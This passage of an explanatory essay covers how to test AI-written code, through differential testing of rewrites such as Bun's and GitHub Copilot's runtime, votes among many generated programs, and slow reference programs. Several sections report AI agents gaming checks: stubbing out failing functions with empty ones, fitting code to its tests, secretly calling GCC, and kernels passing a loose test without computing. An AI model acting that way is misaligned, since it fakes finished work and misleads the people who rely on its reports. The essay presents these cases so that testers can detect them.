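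Bun's developers later began running each of its parsers continuously on automatically generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub more gradually replaced the runtime of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. The runtime is the software that carries out the assistant's work. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the new version at 800,000 lines and says a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before AI agents. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, headlines described the rewrite as the work of one engineer, with $120,000 spent on model fees.

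InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. The old TypeScript code and the new Rust code ran together during the migration, and GitHub kept releasing new versions. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that the command-line version of Copilot now used the Rust runtime, though its interface was still in TypeScript.

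InfoQ names automated testing and human review as the safeguards, but neither requires comparing the two versions' outputs. Working in steps helps locate faults, much as Carlini's mixed kernels did. If something breaks after one pull request, the cause is probably in that request. The steps were still large, averaging more than 6,000 lines each if the 128 pull requests contained all the new code.

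A runtime for an AI assistant is also harder to compare than a compiler. It sends requests to a language model, which may return a different answer to the same request each time, so two correct versions of the runtime can soon behave differently. A tester would have to record the model's answers and replay them to both versions.

### When the older program is wrong

A port, meaning a translation of a program for another language or system, can faithfully copy the original's errors. In Zig, one of Bun's lists had an error that could make the program write just past the end of a block of memory, and the agents copied it into Rust. The error was discovered only because the lower limit on file names made it easier to trigger, and because Rust stops a program that tries to write outside a block. If both versions had stored the same number of names and handled the error in the same way, comparing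 them would not have revealed it.

Kling accepted this risk. The main goal of the first Rust version was to match the C++ version, and correctness was a close second. Test262 provides some protection because its tests come with expected results, as Project Wycheproof's do.

The opposite problem arises when the new program is better than the trusted one. Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust, fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. Some were memory leaks, which a comparison of outputs wouldn't normally detect. Others were crashes or wrong colours in help text, which a comparison would report as discrepancies, with the trusted program at fault. Prisma, a company that runs Bun for its customers, tested the Rust version and found that it behaved better than the stable release the company had been using. Prisma still thought the translated code needed review.

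A security flaw in the older version can look like correct behavior. Bun's `fetch` function, which requests data from websites, could check a website's certificate against a name taken from the request's `Host` header instead of from the web address. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) calls this an insecure default and replaces it. A tester who compared that release with the older one and trusted the older one would report the fix as a bug.

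Some tools for AI rewrites now include differential testing. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and allows small differences in floating-point results. It also generates unusual inputs and plants faults in the new code to see whether the tests detect them. Its highest verdict is "PROVEN", which is too strong a word for a comparison on a limited set of inputs.

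### Features that the older program lacks

A reference program can only be used to test features that it also has. Bun 1.4.1 added HTTP/2 support to its built-in web server. The Zig version of Bun didn't have this feature, so Bun's developers couldn't compare the new code with it.

Sometimes another program can serve as the reference instead. The same release of Bun added Argon2, a method of protecting stored passwords, and Bun's Argon2 output matches that of its competitor Node.js byte for byte. This comparison works for features that follow a published standard, but not for features that only Bun has.

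The reference also becomes less useful as the new program develops. Ladybird's developers can keep comparing their two versions only if they add each new JavaScript feature to both, and Kling expects to retire the C++ version eventually. After that, they can still compare each release with the one before. Claude's compiler needed a similar check late in the project, when new features often broke older ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that each change had to pass before being merged.

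### Code fitted to its tests

An AI agent that works until its tests pass may write code that handles little besides those tests. *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's own description, says that a person wrote test cases and told Claude to pass them. Lattner saw signs of such narrow code in the compiler's design and doubted that the compiler would work well beyond its test suite.

Sumner saw a cruder example while moving Bun to Rust. When the agents had to make the Rust code compile, they got rid of errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty ones. Sumner changed the instructions and, before merging, checked by hand that the tests were actually running.

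Random generation is a good defence because the agent can't see the tests in advance. A compiler could pass a fixed suite of 1,000 programs by storing their outputs, but this wouldn't help with a Csmith program that didn't exist when the agent wrote the code. Claude's compiler passed nearly all of its original tests but failed on many of Csmith's programs when first tested on them, which supports Lattner's doubts. Regehr's later runs suggest that the design was sound enough to repair, at least for the programs those generators can produce.

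### Programs that call the reference

An AI-written compiler could pass every comparison with GCC by secretly running GCC. Both outputs would then come from the same program, so no number of random tests would produce a discrepancy.

Claude's compiler openly used GCC for one part of the Linux kernel. PCs with x86 processors start in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. Claude's compiler could produce correct code for this stage, but the code took up more than 60 kilobytes and the agents couldn't make it smaller, so the compiler called GCC instead. Carlini described this as cheating and listed it among the compiler's limitations. It didn't affect the ARM or RISC-V versions of the kernel. Carlini's demonstration also relied on GCC's assembler and linker because Claude's own were still unreliable.

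Testers can detect such calls by running the new program on a machine without the reference program or a network connection. They can run GCC on a second machine and compare the outputs afterwards. Without GCC, an x86 kernel build with Claude's compiler would stop at the 16-bit stage.

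## Testing AI-written code when no reference program exists

Claude's C compiler had GCC as a reference, but most new programs have no older version or competing program that does the same job. Getting a second implementation used to require a second team of programmers. AI agents can now write ten or fifty versions cheaply. Comparing those versions won't reveal a mistake they all contain, so the method's usefulness depends on how often that happens.

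### Forty-eight versions of one program

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with 23 models in total. Each model wrote the anti-missile program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 combinations of agent, model and language. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples, but no advice on algorithms.

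As in 1986, each program first had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. In 12 of the other 21 cases the agent didn't produce a usable program, in five the program crashed at once, and in four it gave a wrong answer. The researchers ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and counted failures by comparing every output with that of a reference program they had written and tested themselves.

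Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap, because about 85 of the expected 115 joint failures are chance coincidences with one very unreliable program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The 17 Rust programs had 419 joint failures, when about five would be expected if failures were independent.

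The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of those 121 pairs, 87 paired programs from different agents and 81 paired programs in different languages, so changing the agent or the language often made no difference to which inputs failed.

### The wrong circle

Most of the joint failures came from two of the program's 15 conditions, which test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct check finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

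For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the two circles are very different:

```
circumcircle:               centre (5, -12), radius 13
smallest enclosing circle:  centre (5, 0),   radius 5
```

All three points are 13 from (5, −12), so their circumcircle has radius 13. But a circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0) also contains them, since the first two are 5 from its center and the third is 1 from it. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle compares 13 with 6 and wrongly rejects them.

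If no angle of the triangle is larger than 90°, the two circles are the same and the shortcut works. Otherwise, it gives a wrong answer only when the permitted radius lies between the radii of the two circles. The mistake changed the output on 419 of the million inputs, so a program with it had about a 92% chance of passing the 200 admission tests.

The circle conditions in the specification were hard but unambiguous, since whether three points fit inside a circle has only one answer. Two other conditions were ambiguous about which side of an angle to measure. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision it can change the result when three points lie almost in a line.

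### How much voting helps

Ron and colleagues also formed every group of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The one very unreliable program accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other two members of a group can usually outvote it. The worst group failed on 419 inputs. The share with no failures improved less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

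A larger study in July 2026 found that voting helped only modestly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, and measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved:

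```
effectiveness = gain from voting / gain if failures were independent
```

Suppose single programs are right 88% of the time, a vote is right 91% of the time, and a vote among independent programs would be right 95% of the time. Voting then gains 3 percentage points out of a possible 7, so its effectiveness is 3/7, or 0.43. The measured effectiveness was also 0.43 for groups of three, and 0.44 for groups of five. When all the programs came from the same model, it was 0.27 for groups of three and 0.24 for groups of five. Using different languages helped a little, and using different prompts hardly helped at all.

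Even the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the better of the two scored alone. Someone who wants one dependable program may therefore do better using the best model than holding a vote.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On edge cases, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. The study had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which makes an overlap easier to detect, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The greater overlap is a disadvantage for testers, who often choose extreme inputs.

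The models in this study are now old: Claude 3 Haiku is from early 2024, and even the newest, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are from late 2025. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. Ron and colleagues used some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and still found a widespread shared mistake.

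### When a comparison exposes the mistake

Finding a bug takes less independence than winning a vote, and the counts that Ron and colleagues published show how much less. They imply that 18 of the 48 programs used the wrong circle. Because each condition has a yes-or-no answer, programs with this mistake also give the same wrong answer. The 17,296 groups of three therefore divide as follows:

| Programs with the mistake | Groups | Majority vote | Comparison |
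|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4,060 | right | nothing to find |
| one | 7,830 | right | exposes it |
| two | 4,590 | wrong | exposes it |
| three | 816 | wrong | misses it |

The majority vote is wrong in 5,406 groups, but comparing the programs' outputs misses the mistake in only 816 of them. In the other 4,590, two programs are faulty and one is correct, so a tester would see a discrepancy. The tester would have to investigate it, because trusting the majority would mean blaming the correct program.

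Comparing two programs would have exposed the mistake in 540 of the 1,128 possible pairs, where only one program had it. In 153 pairs both had it, so the comparison would have missed it, and in 435 neither had it. A tester who compared one of the faulty programs with another chosen at random from the collection would have a 64% chance of exposing the mistake. The chance would be 87% with two other programs and 96% with three. The tester would also need about 7,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of triggering a mistake this rare.

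None of the 11 admitted programs written with Codex ever failed, so comparing a faulty program with any of them would have exposed the fault. But without a reference program, a tester couldn't have known which agent to choose.

Programs with the same underlying fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 partly correct solutions to a problem about connected values on a grid and found 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these patterns arose because the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored its layout. Such a shared fault weakens a vote among the programs, but a tester can still find it because the programs disagree.

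Some systems generate several programs just to choose one of them. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fuzz one candidate to collect inputs, run all the candidates on those inputs, and choose a program from the larger of two groups that behave alike. This is useful for someone who needs a program immediately, but a tester would also want to know why the others differed. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes TrickCatcher, which is closer to bug finding. It compares an existing program with model-written variants and uses the most common answer among the variants that disagree with the program.

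### Disagreement as a warning

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used disagreement between generated programs to set a lower limit on a model's error rate. Let E be the chance that a generated program gives the wrong output on a random input. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are:

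```
P(disagree) <= P(first wrong) + P(second wrong) = 2E
E >= P(disagree) / 2
```

If two programs from a model disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's average error rate is at least 5%. It could be much higher, because programs that make the same mistake agree.

Valentin and colleagues generated ten programs for each of several hundred short Python exercises from two collections, MBPP and HumanEval, using 16 models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared one program from each of four models on 164 exercises. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, used harder contest problems and compared twelve programs at a time, from either one model or two. They could make their warning more or less sensitive, and one setting caught 95% of wrong programs:

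| Study | Programs compared | Errors caught | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentin and colleagues | 10 from one model | 66–69% of tasks with an error | not measured per program |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 4 from four models | 8 of 15 | 9 of 149 |
| Wei and colleagues | 12 from one model | 95% | 60–82% |
| Wei and colleagues | 12 from two models | 95% | 28–51% |

Valentin and colleagues state that their method never raises a false alarm. This is true only if each task has exactly one correct behaviour, and an alarm shows only that at least one program is wrong, without identifying which. For example, nine correct programs were rejected in *LLMs as a Jury*, each the most common answer to an exercise on which the four models disagreed. Rejecting them was a mistake, but if an exercise had only one correct behaviour, the disagreement still revealed a bug in another model's program.

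Comparing more programs catches more errors. With GPT-4o, comparing two programs caught 33% to 40% of the tasks with an error, comparing ten caught about 70%, and comparing fifty caught just over 80%. Adding inputs helped less than adding programs. On MBPP, using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised the share of these tasks caught from 68% to 74%.

Agreement was much weaker evidence. Even when all ten programs agreed on every input, an average of 19% of their outputs on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval were wrong. Some of these errors may be due to unclear exercise descriptions, which the programs all implemented differently from what the author intended.

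Mughal and Bilal ranked agreement among programs from one model as the weakest kind of evidence, and Wei and colleagues' measurements support this. They had two small models each write six programs per problem and looked at problems where at least three of the six were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved identically in 31% of these problems for one model and 49% for the other. The share fell to 6% when they took three programs from each model.

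A second model can also expose a mistake by accident. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project in which models translated code. An incorrect translation had already passed its checks when the developers tried another model to save money, and the new model's output for that piece of code differed from the first model's.

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for disagreements without running the programs on particular inputs. They used symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and works out which conditions lead to each result. This can in principle find differences that random inputs would almost never trigger. But when Wei and colleagues tried it, the tool often ran out of time on complicated programs and then treated them as equivalent. Comparing outputs on actual inputs gave a better warning.

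### A slow program as the reference

A simple but very slow program can serve as a reference for a fast one. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives an example from a programming contest. Two rows contain the same number of cards, some with letters and some blank. The player can turn each blank card into one of seven letters and rearrange each row, and wins if these moves can make the rows identical.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't solve this problem directly, but it wrote a correct program that tries every possible replacement. Ten blank cards can be replaced in 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) ways, so the program is too slow for the contest's largest inputs, which have 200,000 cards per row. But a tester can run it on thousands of short rows and compare its answers with those of a fast program.

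The same approach would have exposed the wrong circle. A slow program could try many centres on a fine grid, measure the distance from each to the farthest of the three points, and keep the smallest result. In the earlier example, the centre (5, 0) gives 5, while (5, −12) gives 13. The slow program doesn't need a formula for either circle, so it wouldn't repeat the mistake. Its answer is approximate, so the tester should ignore disagreements where the permitted radius is close to the calculated one.

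The main limitation is that the reference works only on small inputs. Comparing against it can't reveal a number that overflows only when there are 100,000 cards, or show that the faster program is still too slow on large inputs.

Speed matters for GPU kernels, small programs that do calculations such as matrix multiplication on graphics processors. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) compared 24 kernels with slow, high-precision versions run on an ordinary processor. Nine of the kernels contained a deliberately inserted bug of a kind language models are known to make. The comparison flagged all nine and passed the 15 correct ones. A standard check, which used one input size and allowed larger differences, passed all 24.

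One of the bugs was in softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1:

```
share of x = e^x / (sum of e^x over the whole list)
```

For the list 0, 0, 0, each share is 1/3. A kernel processes numbers in blocks of fixed size, so with blocks of four it has to fill one empty place. The correct filler is minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel used 0, which adds e⁰ = 1, so each share became 1/4. A list that exactly fills its blocks needs no filler, so it can't reveal the bug. The faulty kernel passed all ten tests with regular sizes but failed six of ten with sizes chosen to be awkward. Sarkar planted all nine bugs, so the experiment doesn't show how many bugs of other kinds the method would catch.

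Even with a correct reference, the comparison can be too lenient. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a softmax test with 393,216 numbers in each list. Every correct output was about 0.0000025, but the test allowed differences of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. Two AI-written kernels passed without doing the calculation.

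The reference can also be wrong, so *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) tests its checker on 19 deliberate cheats, which it should reject, and on known-good kernels, which it should accept.

### Working backwards from the answer

A tester can also ask a model to write a second program that reverses the first. If the first turns a date into text, the second turns the text back into a date, which should match the original. The two programs need different methods, so they are less likely to contain matching mistakes than two attempts at the same program.

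Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, used this approach on contest problems. On one problem, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time and made the same mistake 23% of the time, so a vote would usually choose the mistake. Checking against a reversed problem identified the correct program. Across three models, a program that agreed with a solution to a reversed problem was about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed a condition the model had written to describe a right answer.

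Some problems can't be reversed exactly, because several inputs give the same output. Squaring either 2 or −2 gives 4, so the reverse program has to return both numbers. Other problems have several correct outputs. If the task is to replace the question marks in "??" so that the text contains an "a", then "aa" and "ab" are both right, and two correct programs may disagree. Dai and colleagues handle this by having another program list every valid answer. They check the list against a reversed program, then check that the original program's answer is on it. The list can be very long, so this also works best on small inputs.

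### Older versions and unclear specifications

Comparing a program with its previous version also flags deliberate changes, so the value of the comparison depends on how many of the differences are bugs. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, had a language model write tests that passed on the old version of Meta's code and failed on a proposed new one. After filtering the results, they asked engineers about 41 such differences. Eight were confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The engineers could usually dismiss an intended change in a few minutes, so the testing was worthwhile for risky changes to important systems even at this low success rate.

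If two versions are based on the same misunderstanding of what users want, comparing them won't reveal it. Comparing programs by separate authors can sometimes reveal a misunderstanding, but only if each author works from the original request. If one model turns the request into a detailed plan and five others write code from that plan, a mistake in the plan will affect all five programs.

Dai and colleagues give the example of a request to extract all customers from a file. One program might print the names while another saves them, and one might sort them while another keeps the original order. Their outputs would differ, but neither program would have a bug. The useful response is to ask whoever made the request which behaviour they want, and to clarify the specification. Ron and colleagues suggest automating part of this by using failures that many programs share to find unclear passages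 in a specification.

### Code that no other author can write

The best model may write a program that no other model or person could reproduce. Testers may still be able to write a slower version, or one that reverses the computation, since both can be much easier to write. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone can multiply the proposed factors and compare the product with the original number.

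A weaker author's version can also help, but the tester will have far more discrepancies to investigate. Suppose the strong program fails on one input in 10,000 and the weak one on one in ten. In a million independent tests, the strong program would fail about 100 times and the weak one about 100,000. If their failures were independent, the weak program would be right on about 90 of the inputs where the strong one failed, so those failures would show up as discrepancies. The tester would have to find them among roughly 100,000 discrepancies, nearly all caused by the weak program. Fixing the weak program's most common faults first would make the search easier, but its author may not be able to fix them.

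Another option is to have the strong model write the program again. This can reveal careless mistakes that it makes in only one attempt. It is much less likely to reveal a consistent misunderstanding, because the model can repeat the same wrong behaviour, as the small models did in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

The tester can also use methods that need only one program, such as Orion's deletions for compilers and STORM's formulas with known answers for solvers. These methods require knowing either the answer in advance or how a change to the input should affect the output. For a program that designs a drug or forecasts an economy, the tester may know neither and may have no way to write a slow version, so the only way to check the answer may be to wait for trial results or for the forecast date to pass.
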